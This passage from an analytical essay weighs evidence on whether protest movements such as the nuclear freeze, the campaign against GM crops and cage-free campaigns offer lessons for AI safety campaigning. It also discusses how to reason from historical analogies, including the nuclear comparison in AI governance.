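These ranges are Harrison's judgements and are not based on a formula or data set. Apart from GM crops, which he studied at length, he spent two to five hours on each case. He rated protest highly in the SCoPEx case because Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, an indigenous body, demanded that a test in northern Sweden stop, and Harvard's advisory committee suspended it about a month later. His estimate for SPICE is lower because some of its engineers had applied for a related patent, and the lead scientist cited that conflict of interest as the reason for cancelling.

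Harrison first defined the effect of protests as 100% minus the probability that the outcome would have happened without them. A reader pointed out that this treats an outcome as certain once people have protested for it, which overstates the effect, and Harrison changed the definition. Another reader objected that none of these campaigns had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison replied that what companies actually spend matters more than what they could spend, and that German energy companies had about €73 billion in extra profits at stake.

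The estimates tend to be higher where one government or university could decide alone, and lower where several countries had to agree. This isn't independent evidence that an AI treaty would be hard for campaigners to influence, because someone who already believed that about treaties would have produced the same pattern. All eleven decisions also went the protesters' way, so the list can't show how often protest fails.

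### What successful movements had in common

Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how societies come to care about more kinds of beings, tried to make such comparisons more systematic by combining its own five case studies with several by other researchers. The movements included those against slavery, abortion and the death penalty, and those for prisoners' rights and Fair Trade. The institute's researcher scored each movement on whether it had changed institutions, individual behaviour and public opinion, and whether the institutions it targeted had accepted it. He also estimated how each had divided its resources between tactics, then checked whether the movements that devoted a larger share to a tactic also ranked higher on success.

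Movements that spent more on education and changing attitudes tended to do better. Those that spent more on company campaigns tended to do worse, which is surprising given the success of the cage-free campaigns. Sentience Institute also cites evidence that such campaigns can be very cost-effective. With so few movements, one or two can produce a correlation, and Fair Trade may have had limited success for reasons unrelated to its tactics. The same person judged both the tactics and the results.

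Across the cases, companies seem to give way most easily over a product that brings in only a small part of their profits. This fits the case of supermarkets and GM soya, but it is discouraging for anyone trying to stop Anthropic or OpenAI from building new models, which are nearly their whole business. Movements also seem to do better if credible professionals take up the cause before the general public does. British abolitionism and AI safety both began this way. The American Anti-Slavery Society instead recruited members quickly, but won little until it changed its approach.

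Sentience Institute also concludes that legislators sometimes act without public support and, on what it calls weak evidence, that a high profile can make a law harder to pass. A campaigner from Animal Rebellion, a British group that uses civil disobedience, replied that a movement could win technical changes without public support but then struggle to win something larger, such as an end to factory farming. He thought Extinction Rebellion had shifted British opinion for about £500,000, which would make public support much cheaper than the case studies suggest. His evidence was a graph of opinion over time, but other events in the climate debate during those months may also have contributed to the shift.

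All these comparisons start from movements that somebody thought worth studying. The sociologist William Gamson avoided this selection bias in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) by drawing groups at random. According to a review of the research by Fuller, Gamson chose 53 of the hundreds of groups that had existed in the United States between 1800 and 1945, and 49% of them won most or all of what they sought. That success rate is higher than the usual view of protest as futile would suggest. Many of the groups were labour unions or reform societies that few people now remember.

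Gamson found that groups that tried to replace the people in power nearly always failed, and that groups that split into factions did worse than the rest. He also thought that centralised, formally organised groups had an advantage. Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data in *The Weakness of Organization* (1980) and argued that organisation and tactics made no detectable difference among groups that did not want to displace their opponents. Most of these groups eventually won, and they tended to win during national crises such as wars and depressions. Gamson rejected this reading. In 1992 Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof reanalysed the same 53 groups and again found that factional splits and the wish to displace opponents were associated with failure.

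Goldstone's argument fits the idea of a trigger event, since it implies that organisers should worry less about perfecting their methods than about lasting until a crisis comes. The warning about displacement is harder to apply. A safety test leaves an AI company in business, but the company might resist a permanent ban on superintelligence as if its survival were at stake.

### Nonviolent campaigns and the 3.5% figure

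Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan assembled a much larger data set for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), covering 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or break away from a state. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mostly to participation. Far more people will join a march or a strike than an armed group, and a broad crowd is more likely to include relatives of the soldiers and officials whose obedience the government needs.

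Campaigners don't choose their methods at random, so some may have turned to violence because they faced a harsher government. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to correct for this with statistical controls, but these can't capture every difference between campaigns. Nonviolent movements that a government crushed at the start may also be missing from their data, because a campaign had to reach a certain size before anyone recorded it.

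Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5% of the population took part in its largest event. Activists, including Extinction Rebellion, adopted the figure as a target, which would mean about 12 million people in the United States. In 2020 Chenoweth cautioned that two campaigns had failed despite passing the threshold, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain after 2011, and that most successful campaigns had never reached it. The figure also came from campaigns that were not aiming for it, and a movement that concentrates on one enormous event may neglect the years of organising that usually preceded such turnout.

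Campaigns also succeed less often than they used to. Only about a third of nonviolent campaigns begun since 2010 have achieved their aim, although violent ones have done even worse. Chenoweth (2025), in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, calls the decline historic and attributes it partly to technology, which autocratic governments have been quicker to exploit than their opponents.

Campaigns to topple governments are a doubtful guide to regulating AI. A dictator's fall is a single event, whereas regulation means drafting rules, passing them and enforcing them for years. These campaigns also win when soldiers, civil servants and workers stop obeying the government. The closest equivalent in AI would be researchers refusing en masse to work, and they are far fewer than 3.5% of any country's population. In a democracy, a determined 3.5% can lose to a less determined majority at the next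 election. A modest reform may need many fewer people, though. Campaigners against GM crops and battery cages won with far less than 3.5% of the population taking part.

Gamson's findings on violence conflict with Chenoweth and Stephan's. Eight of his 53 groups used violence, and most of the eight won something. He suspected that these groups turned to violence because they were already strong and impatient, which would make violence more a sign of coming success than a cause of it. Eight groups from before 1945, several of them in violent labour disputes, are a poor basis for advice today.

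### What happened when it rained on a protest

Protests are more likely to happen where people already agree with them, so a county that votes the protesters' way might have done so anyway. Researchers can use rain to address this problem. If two counties had the same chance of rain on the day of a protest and it rained in only one, the difference in crowd size was due to luck. Any later difference between the counties is probably an effect of the protest.

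*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) applied this method to the Tea Party. It compared 2,758 American counties by the weather on 15 April 2009, when conservatives rallied across the country against taxes and government spending. In the 2010 midterm elections, Republicans did worse in the counties where rain had kept people at home. *Do protests work?* (Dickens, 2025), a review of the best studies of this kind, reports that each additional protester was associated with about 12.6 more Republican votes, though it misdates the election to 2012. The Democratic share didn't rise where it rained, so the rallies seem to have brought more conservatives to the polls without converting anyone. Members of Congress from places that stayed dry that day also went on to vote more conservatively.

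Madestam and his colleagues checked the method by repeating the calculation with the weather on 627 other dates. The weather on almost none of those dates predicted the election as well as the weather on the day of the rallies did. Rain in April 2009 also did not predict the 2008 election, as one would expect if the rallies were the cause.

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied black-led protest in the 1960s. After the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, riots broke out in many American cities, but less often where it rained. White voters near the violence moved towards the Republicans that November, and Wasow estimates that the riots may have cost the Democrats the presidency. He also found that counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats, especially when the police or white mobs had attacked the protesters. This second finding is weaker because it comes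 from matching similar counties rather than using rainfall, and protesters may have chosen places where opinion was already changing.

Dickens found three other studies that used the weather.

| Protest | Result | Estimated change | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share | +1.6 points | Rain may have affected more than attendance |
| Riots, 1968 | Democratic share among white voters | −5.6 points | Riots differ from planned protest |
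| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for environmental spending | +0.9 points | Could be chance, except among the under-20s |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of women candidates | +2.5 points | Rain didn't predict attendance, so the study combined other weather measures |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share | +2.7 points | Weather before the protests predicted the votes too |

The Earth Day study, by Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy (2023), also looked at people's health. Counties where it rained on 22 April 1970 had more birth defects a decade later, and rain on the surrounding days made no such difference. The likely explanation is that the demonstrations reduced pollution, although only one of the five pollutants in the study showed a clear change.

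Researchers disagree about the result in the last row of the table. Klein Teeselink and Melios present it as causal in *Weather to protest* and support it with a second method, which compares how places changed over time. But when they tested nine periods in which rain should not have mattered, they found a statistically significant effect in six. They attribute this to wet springs that lead into wet summers. Dickens was not convinced and excluded the study from his combined estimate, which seems right.

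Dickens estimates that a nonviolent protest raised support for its side by about 1.6 percentage points where the weather was good. The estimate averages results for the Tea Party, the Women's March and Earth Day, and treats the Earth Day survey answers as votes. To see how much unpublished null results might matter, he added an imaginary study with no effect for each real one, which halved the estimate. Dickens, who discloses that he has given money to PauseAI US, considers it 90% likely that protests work in some contexts.

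Rain may also affect votes by making a rally less cheerful and worse to watch on television, so the figure of 12.6 votes per protester probably credits each person with some of the effect of the whole event. Even at that rate, the 300 people at PauseAI's London march in February 2026 would have gained fewer than 4,000 votes, in a country where almost 29 million people voted at the last general election. The Tea Party also had a major party ready to benefit, whereas someone persuaded by an AI protester to vote for safety would not know whom to vote for.

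All the protests in the table were national, American and very large, and most were for things that much of the public already wanted. They are good evidence that mass protest can change elections, but weak evidence about small marches for a demand that most people have never considered.

### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

PauseAI's leader thinks that blockades hurt the whole cause, but a radical flank effect could mean that they help his group. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) tested the first possibility in six experiments. Participants read about protesters who behaved either moderately or in harmful or highly disruptive ways, such as vandalising property or blocking a highway. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Extreme behaviour consistently reduced support for the movement, and in five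 of the six experiments it also reduced support for the cause. Participants thought the behaviour immoral and identified less with the protesters. The dilemma is that such behaviour also attracts more attention than moderate protest.

Feinberg and Willer then worked with Brent Simpson on *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), in which 2,772 people read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the animal rights or climate movement. The moderate group gained support when the radical group used radical tactics, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison, but not when the radical group only had more radical demands.

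The two papers are compatible because they measure different things. A group that blocks a road loses support for itself and probably for its cause, while a separate group that stays on the pavement gains some support. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI, but Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would not. Any benefit from the blockades depends, as Leicht says, on people knowing which group is which, and participants in the experiment had just read a clear description of both.

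Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that radical groups can increase support for moderate ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that moderate civil rights organisations had received more money from outside donors as black radicals became more prominent in the 1960s. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The study had no comparison group, because everyone in Britain could hear about the protest.

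Grist reports that a review of 50 recent studies found climate protests tend to sway media coverage, and that evidence is mounting in favour of disruptive tactics when more mainstream efforts accompany them. This is harder to reconcile with Feinberg's experiments. One explanation is that people in an experiment judge a protest a minute after reading about it, while real disruption starts weeks of public argument about the cause. Another is that the British and American publics already knew and mostly accepted the case for acting on climate change, so disruption did little damage. AI safety could not count on the public already knowing and accepting its case.

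A 2021 analysis by Orazani and colleagues combined 16 studies, nearly all of them experiments, and found that people support a cause more after reading about nonviolent protest than after reading about violence. The difference was smaller in unpublished studies than in published ones, but still present. Attacks like the one on Sam Altman's home are wrong, and this analysis and Wasow's findings suggest that they also harm the cause people associate with them.

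### Which warnings about AI move people

Several recent experiments tested messages about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 people responded to messages on different themes. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper recommends building support around everyday worries and then using that support to win rules that also reduce the larger risks.

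*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* relays the results of a larger trial by Social Change Lab, which reached a similar conclusion about extinction in March 2026. The trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Since the top harm scored exactly 100, the scores are probably relative, not percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is a much better measure than what people say they might do.

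The two studies agree about extinction, but jobs ranked at the top in one and in the middle in the other. Differences in country and wording could explain this. Transformer reports a different ranking from Social Change Lab research, in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Seeing a threat is a different outcome from acting on it, so a campaigner who reads only results about perceived threat could choose the wrong message.

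The low score for extinction may be due more to how people described it than to the subject. In the experiment behind *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was set in the future and described one identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It did better than real cases from the news. So a harm that hasn't happened yet can move people if they can picture someone suffering it.

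An average can also be misleading for a movement that needs only a small minority. A message that doesn't move most readers might still persuade one in a thousand to volunteer regularly, and no experiment of this size could detect them. PauseAI's best week of recruiting followed Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction, which is hard to explain if the subject always repels people. The experiments are probably the better guide to filling a public meeting, but they are little help in finding committed organisers.

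*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* treats turnout at real events as confirmation of the trial. It compares PauseAI's London march with a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania, which got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less time than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

Some critics of AI safety worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. A coalition can therefore warn about both, at least as far as audience reactions are concerned.

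The public may not need much more persuading that something is wrong. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and used signatures on Change.org petitions as one measure. They found people knew little about AI and automation, were widely pessimistic about the effect on jobs, and already wanted government to act.

### From attention to laws

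The evidence is strongest for protest's short-term effects and weakest for its influence on policy, which is what campaigners ultimately want. In a 2022 review of the research, Social Change Lab had strong confidence that protest movements can have significant short-term effects, medium confidence that they can shift votes by 2 to 5% and public opinion by up to 10%, and low confidence that they influence policy. A critic of *Protest movements*, the group's summary of its work, objected that the group had rated evidence by the number of studies in favour, when a thousand studies of something useless would produce about 50 positive results by chance. Dickens agrees that Social Change Lab trusted individual studies too much but thinks its main conclusions hold up.

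Academics who study social movements are more confident. *Social Change and Protests* (Apollo Surveys, 2023) found that 90% of those surveyed thought nonviolent climate protests aimed at government were at least somewhat effective. These academics know the research well, but their views may be skewed by selection, since people who doubt that protest matters seldom make a career of studying it.

The few studies that look for effects beyond opinion are hard to interpret. *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026), published by Climate Emergency Fund, which funds such protests, cites research on American states between 1990 and 2007. States with more frequent protests had lower carbon dioxide emissions, even after the researchers controlled for residents' ideology, while the number of environmental lobbying groups made no significant difference. This seems to favour outside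 strategies over inside ones, but it may understate the effect of lobbying, because lobbyists may gather in the states where emissions are high and the fight is hardest.

Studies agree more about infighting. The academics in the Apollo Surveys study named it, along with a lack of clear political objectives, as the most important internal threat to a movement, and Gamson's data support this view. *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), a Social Change Lab report on groups working on AI, describes a small field divided between people who fight present harms and people who fear extinction. It recommends better coordination and money for local organising. The report doesn't test any tactics, so its recommendations are only as reliable as the research on other movements that supports them.

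A movement can be united even if its groups use different tactics. Cathy Rogers told Transformer that the climate movement's main lesson is the value of this variety, with some groups trying to change how the public thinks and others pressing for particular reforms. Gamson counted a split inside one organisation as factionalism, and AI safety had such a split when Stop AI broke away from PauseAI. Gamson's results suggest that a split weakens the group it happens in, while Simpson's suggest that PauseAI might look better afterwards because the people who block doors are in a different organisation. Both could be true, since a group can lose some of its most energetic members and still become easier for outsiders to like.

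## What the cases share, and what an analogy can establish

The six cases differ in what campaigners asked for, how they pressed for it and what helped them.

| Case | Main ask | Main tactic | Supporting conditions | Outcome | Claimed differences it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | A halt by both superpowers | Referendums and marches | Familiar danger, churches and unions, alarming talk by officials | No freeze, but earlier talks and a treaty with disputed causes | Irreversibility, rivalry |
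| GM crops in Europe | No GM food in shops, no new approvals | Pressure on supermarkets and regulators | A cheap substitute, an approval law, a recent food scandal | Approvals stopped for about five years, and planting stayed rare | Unseen harm, effect of alarm on investment |
| American environmentalism | Limits on pollution, later on greenhouse gases | Mass protest, lobbying, work with politicians | Visible pollution, two parties that wanted credit | Strong laws in 1970, then a party split over climate | Danger to everyone, shortage of time |
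| Farmed animals | Cage-free eggs | Private requests backed by public campaigns | Many buyers, low cost, hens that people can count | Far fewer caged hens, many late or broken pledges | Changing asks, missing measures |
| Recombinant DNA | A delay to two kinds of experiment | A letter from leading researchers | A small field, a short delay, little money at stake | Everyone waited, then worked under rules | People who warn and also build |
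| AI safety since 2023 | A pause, and state laws | Letters, lobbying, protest, election money | Dramatic AI news, rich donors, a large state willing to act | No general pause, but disclosure laws in two states | Shortage of time, changing asks, effect of warnings on investment |

Campaigns did best when the people they addressed could concede without losing much. Supermarkets could sell ordinary soya instead, and few biologists lost much by waiting seven months. Monsanto had a great deal to lose from the GM campaign, but the campaigners didn't need its agreement. When the people who had to grant a demand stood to lose more, as with an energy tax or a halt to models beyond GPT-4, the demand mostly failed or returned in a weaker form.

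Outside events often helped. Mad cow disease, Reagan's officials and the launch of ChatGPT all made people more receptive to warnings, but the cage-free campaign succeeded without any such event. Large crowds were even less consistently important. They were central to the nuclear freeze campaign and Earth Day, but the GM, cage-free and DNA campaigns did without them. Popularity did not reliably produce policy either, since the nuclear freeze was popular but never took effect.

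These patterns may have nothing to do with why the campaigns succeeded or failed. To use one as a guide to AI, a campaigner needs some reason to think that it reflects a cause of those outcomes and that the same cause would affect AI campaigns.

### Why counting likenesses doesn't work

An argument from analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with a case people want to understand, the target. The two are alike in certain respects and the source has some further feature, so the arguer concludes that the target has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reports that nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for deciding which such arguments are good.

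More likenesses make an analogy stronger only if they are relevant to its conclusion. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth. They orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But Reid didn't know whether having a moon affects a planet's ability to support life, so it was unclear how much that likeness should count.

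The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a better method in 1966. She wrote the features of the source in one column and those of the target in another. Horizontal relations run across the columns and show where the cases are alike or different. Vertical relations run down a column and show how the features of one case are connected. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. She also rejected an analogy if the target was known to lack something essential to how the source worked. Physicists once modelled heat on a flowing fluid, for example, but Hesse considered that analogy unacceptable because a fluid is conserved as it flows and heat turned out not to be.

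The campaigns against GM crops and advanced AI are alike in many ways. Both oppose a new commercial technology dominated by a few large companies, and campaigners in both fear harms that are mostly forecasts. But supermarkets gave way to the campaign against GM crops because they could sell ordinary soya instead, and businesses that use AI have no equivalent substitute. The similarities therefore give little reason to expect a boycott of AI to work.

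Paul Bartha's 2010 "articulation model" starts with the vertical relations. A good argument must have a "prior association", a clear connection within the source case between the known likenesses and the feature the arguer wants to transfer. It must also have potential for generalization, meaning that the same connection could hold in the target and no critical difference rules it out. The connection doesn't have to be a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He couldn't say how the shared properties were linked to this attraction, so he proposed an experiment to test his guess.

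A similarity between two cases can count against the conclusion of an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more closely today. But cold hinders life, so the analogy gives more support to life on ancient Mars. Similarly, rivalry between great powers makes AI more like nuclear weapons, but it was an obstacle to the nuclear freeze campaign, so it is a reason to expect a similar AI campaign to face difficulty.

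Many analogies are meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this kind of plausibility from probability. Franklin's list justified an experiment but didn't establish how likely it was to succeed.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright studies a similar problem in public policy. In *Evidence*, she separates three claims that researchers often conflate: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good experiment can establish the first, but a government deciding what to do needs evidence for the third.

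Her main example is a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that fed children and taught pregnant mothers about nutrition. Malnutrition fell significantly, and World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three quarters of the fall. The Bank then funded a similar project in Bangladesh. After six years, carers in the project areas had learned more about feeding children, but malnutrition was as common there as elsewhere. One likely reason is that mothers often didn't control the food. In many households men did the shopping and a mother-in-law decided who ate what.

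Cartwright (2013), in *Knowing what we are talking about*, says that a result in one place is evidence about another only if two further facts hold. The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and the new place must have all the supporting conditions that the policy needs. She expresses the relationship in an equation, where *u* is a person or place in the study, *X* is the policy, *Y* is the outcome, *a* is a baseline and *W* is the effect of other causes:

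*Y*(*u*) = *a*(*u*) + *β*(*u*)*X*(*u*) + *W*(*u*)

An ideal randomised trial reveals the average effect of each unit of a policy among the people studied. That effect depends on supporting conditions and can fall to zero without them. For the Tea Party rallies, one such condition was probably a major party ready to benefit, which AI marches lack.

The causal connection can also change once people try to use it. Cartwright notes that Chicago School economists objected to government intervention on these grounds, because people may change their habits in response to a policy. Companies can likewise adapt to campaigns. A tactic that surprised supermarkets in 1998 may be less effective against an AI company whose staff have read about it.

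### Listing likenesses and differences

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May based their book *Thinking in Time* on a Harvard course they taught for officials on using history. According to The New York Review of Books, they recommend that decision-makers first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. They should then list the similarities and differences between the present and the past case before drawing a lesson.

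When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman thought of the 1930s, when democracies had failed to stop Hitler, Mussolini and Japan. He sent troops, a decision Neustadt and May support. But the lesson of the 1930s was to repel an invader and restore the border. Truman's forces went on into North Korea, China entered the war, and the fighting lasted until 1953. If Truman had listed the likenesses and differences between Korea and the 1930s, he might have seen that the analogy no longer applied once his forces crossed the border.

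A list of similarities and differences can also mislead if it compares the wrong moments. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a memorandum on whether the French defeat in Vietnam was a useful analogy for the American war there. He found many differences and almost no similarities. For example, France had fought to keep a colony, and its war was unpopular at home, while American voters had just elected Johnson by a huge margin. But Bundy compared the start of the American war with the end of the French one in 1954. If he had chosen France in 1950 or 1951, or asked what America might look like by 1968, the two wars would have seemed more alike.

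Comparing PauseAI's London march of about 300 people with the million who gathered in Central Park in 1982 is the same mistake. A fairer comparison for a movement that is still small is the freeze campaign in 1980, when it was asking for votes in three state Senate districts. Even that comparison doesn't imply that AI safety will grow in the same way.

Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) uses interviews and declassified documents to study the same decisions about Vietnam. He argues that leaders use analogies to work out what to do as well as to justify choices they have already made. He also argues that three analogies (Korea, the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu) can account for America's choices. A bad analogy can therefore lead to a bad decision.

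Analogies also persuade the public. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* describes experiments in which analogies increased Americans' confidence in their leaders' foreign policy decisions. AI campaigners may gain supporters by invoking the nuclear freeze, but the analogy's appeal is not evidence that the freeze is a good model.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *History and Foreign Policy* (2016) recommends comparing the present with two, three or four past cases, because using only one can limit people to a single way of seeing the problem. It also warns that two historical situations nearly always have more differences than similarities. A long list of differences between AI and nuclear weapons is therefore expected and doesn't by itself count against the comparison.

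### Four ways to misread the record

People looking for lessons usually start with movements that succeeded, because those are the ones they have heard of. In an invented example, 10 of 100 movements succeeded. All 10 held marches, but so did 80 of the 90 that failed.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marched | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Did not march | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Of the 90 movements that marched, 10 succeeded, or about 11%, compared with 10% of all movements, so knowing that a movement marched hardly changes the estimate of its chances. Someone who studied only the successes would miss this, because every one of them marched, and might conclude that marching caused their success. None of the 10 movements that stayed at home succeeded, but if marching made no difference, the successes would still all fall among the marchers about a third of the time. To learn whether marching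 helps, a researcher also has to look for the failures, as William Gamson did.

Campaigners also take credit for things that would have happened without them. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* says that by the early 1990s the freeze campaign, with help from other disarmament groups, had achieved its objectives. Both superpowers had stopped nuclear tests by the end of 1992, but by then the Soviet Union no longer existed, which gave the American government a strong reason to stop regardless of the campaign. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) counts two United Nations resolutions in favour of a verifiable freeze among the campaign's victories. Those resolutions show that many governments liked the idea, but they didn't oblige either superpower to do anything. Many accounts of the freeze are by people who took part in it, which can add to this problem.

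Another mistake is to pick the reference class that gives the answer one wants. An optimist about AI safety could cite Gamson's groups, about half of which succeeded, while a pessimist could cite Chenoweth's nonviolent campaigns since 2010, of which only about a third did. AI safety doesn't clearly belong in either class. It helps to choose the class before looking up its success rate, and to explain why the features that define it should affect the result. If several classes seem reasonable and give very different rates, the estimate should be a wide range.

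Even a well-chosen set of cases may be too small to show what causes success. Suppose success depends on five conditions, each either present or absent. There are 32 possible combinations, and six cases can illustrate at most six of them. Many explanations will then fit all the cases equally well. For example, low cost to the target could explain the outcomes of the GM, egg and DNA campaigns, but so could the fact that none of them needed Congress to pass a law.

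The six cases aren't independent of one another. Campaigners copy each other, and AI safety campaigners have deliberately copied the nuclear freeze movement. If both movements used a tactic, this may only mean that one had read about the other.

### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works deal with four problems: the early control of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that "the nuclear analogy" is many analogies. Some researchers study the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, while others study the inspection of nuclear materials or the regulation of power stations. A researcher who has settled on nuclear technology as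 the source can therefore still choose the reference class.

Critics often object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare, since private companies develop AI and people can use it for almost anything. Governments also agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about those of the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison has three uses that don't require the two to be closely alike.

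An analogy can supply concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In their version, each country would hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because its rivals could attack its AI infrastructure. We can't tell from the nuclear case whether this threat would deter anyone, because that depends on facts about AI.

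The comparison can also show what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and warn that AI proposals which lock in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. Differences between nuclear technology and AI are useful too. Many researchers have examined proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor nuclear materials, and concluded that software is much harder to monitor than uranium, so some of them focus on chips, which inspectors can count. But chips are an imperfect substitute for uranium, because they give off no radiation to detect, and once a developer releases a trained model, others can use it without repeating the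 training.

Finally, nuclear history can make bold proposals, such as international control of AI, harder to dismiss as unthinkable. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy, and governments seriously discussed it for a few years after the war. But the post-war proposals failed, so the fact that leaders discussed them is weak evidence that anything similar would work now.

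Hatz's review is good evidence that people use the comparison in these three ways. It is much weaker evidence of whether the comparison helps them, and it can't show how often the comparison improves a decision, because Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Researchers who looked into the comparison and gave up on it would seldom have written such a work.

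### Applying the two-sided freeze to AI

The part of the nuclear freeze campaign that AI safety advocates could most easily borrow is Randall Forsberg's demand that both superpowers halt the arms race. Whether they should borrow it depends partly on what it achieved. The demand won wide public support but didn't produce a freeze, and these two results depended on different conditions.

The 1982 polls are unusually good evidence that the demand was popular partly because it was two-sided. A dissertation, *Nuclear-freeze movement in the United States, 1979-1984*, says that higher military spending, careless rhetoric, a breakdown in arms control, a recession and disputes among America's allies also created an opportunity for a movement. The first five rows of the table concern public support, and the last three concern an agreement between governments.

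| What helped in the 1980s | AI in late 2026 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The halt would bind both rivals | Some campaigners ask for this and others don't | Yes, if they choose it |
| People already feared the weapons | Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but many worry mainly about jobs | Partly |
| People thought both sides had enough weapons | Existing models would stay in use, but many people still want better ones | Doubtful |
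| Churches and unions supplied members | Unions and some religious groups have signed a declaration, but few churches are campaigning | Partly |
| The government's conduct alarmed voters | Accidents at AI companies and warnings from their staff alarm some voters | Partly |
| Two governments owned nearly all the weapons | Private companies develop AI, mostly in two countries | Partly |
| Each side could check much of what the other did | Researchers have proposed ways to monitor chips, but no inspectors are in place | Not yet |
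| A new Soviet leader wanted an agreement | President Trump refuses to slow down, and China's state media distrust American proposals | No |

Neustadt and May suggest separating what is known from what is unclear and what is presumed. We know that Americans disliked the idea of a nuclear freeze that favoured the Soviet Union. It is unclear whether they would feel the same way about an AI freeze that favoured China, since fewer people imagine an AI model as a weapon pointed at them. Campaigners presume that China would agree to a freeze if enough Americans demanded one.

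The strongest conclusion that follows is that a demand for American and Chinese developers to stop together would plausibly be more popular in the United States than a demand for American developers to stop alone. Both demands could still be unpopular. But the difference gives campaigners who say only "Freeze AI Now" a reason to consider mentioning China.

The analogy doesn't support the further conclusion that a popular two-sided demand would lead to a treaty. None of the three conditions in the table that bear on this fully holds. A joint freeze would also preserve any American lead, which may give China the same reason to refuse that the Soviet Union had when it rejected the Baruch Plan. Hatz reports Boudreaux's view that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in limits. Campaigners might therefore need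 to offer China something beyond a halt, such as a share in the benefits of existing AI, which could make the demand less popular at home.

Campaigners could test the modest conclusion cheaply. A pollster could randomly split a sample into groups and ask one about an American freeze and another about a joint one, using otherwise identical wording. A third group's question could say that China might cheat. The results would be better evidence about American opinion in 2026 than more reading about 1982, although opinions can change once opponents start spending money.

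### What an analogy can and cannot do

One past case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. The 1987 missile treaty, for example, refutes the claim that competition always prevents restraint, though competition may still prevent it in AI. Past cases can also suggest tactics that nobody in AI safety had thought of, such as looking for a buyer who would lose less than the producer by conceding.

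Analogies can also reveal possible failures, and a warning of failure often needs less evidence than a recommendation. Nobody knows whether AI will divide American voters as climate change did, but finding a few Republican spokespeople takes little effort, so even a moderate chance of such a split would justify it. A warning needs much better support if heeding it would require campaigners to give up something valuable, such as their alliance with trade unions.

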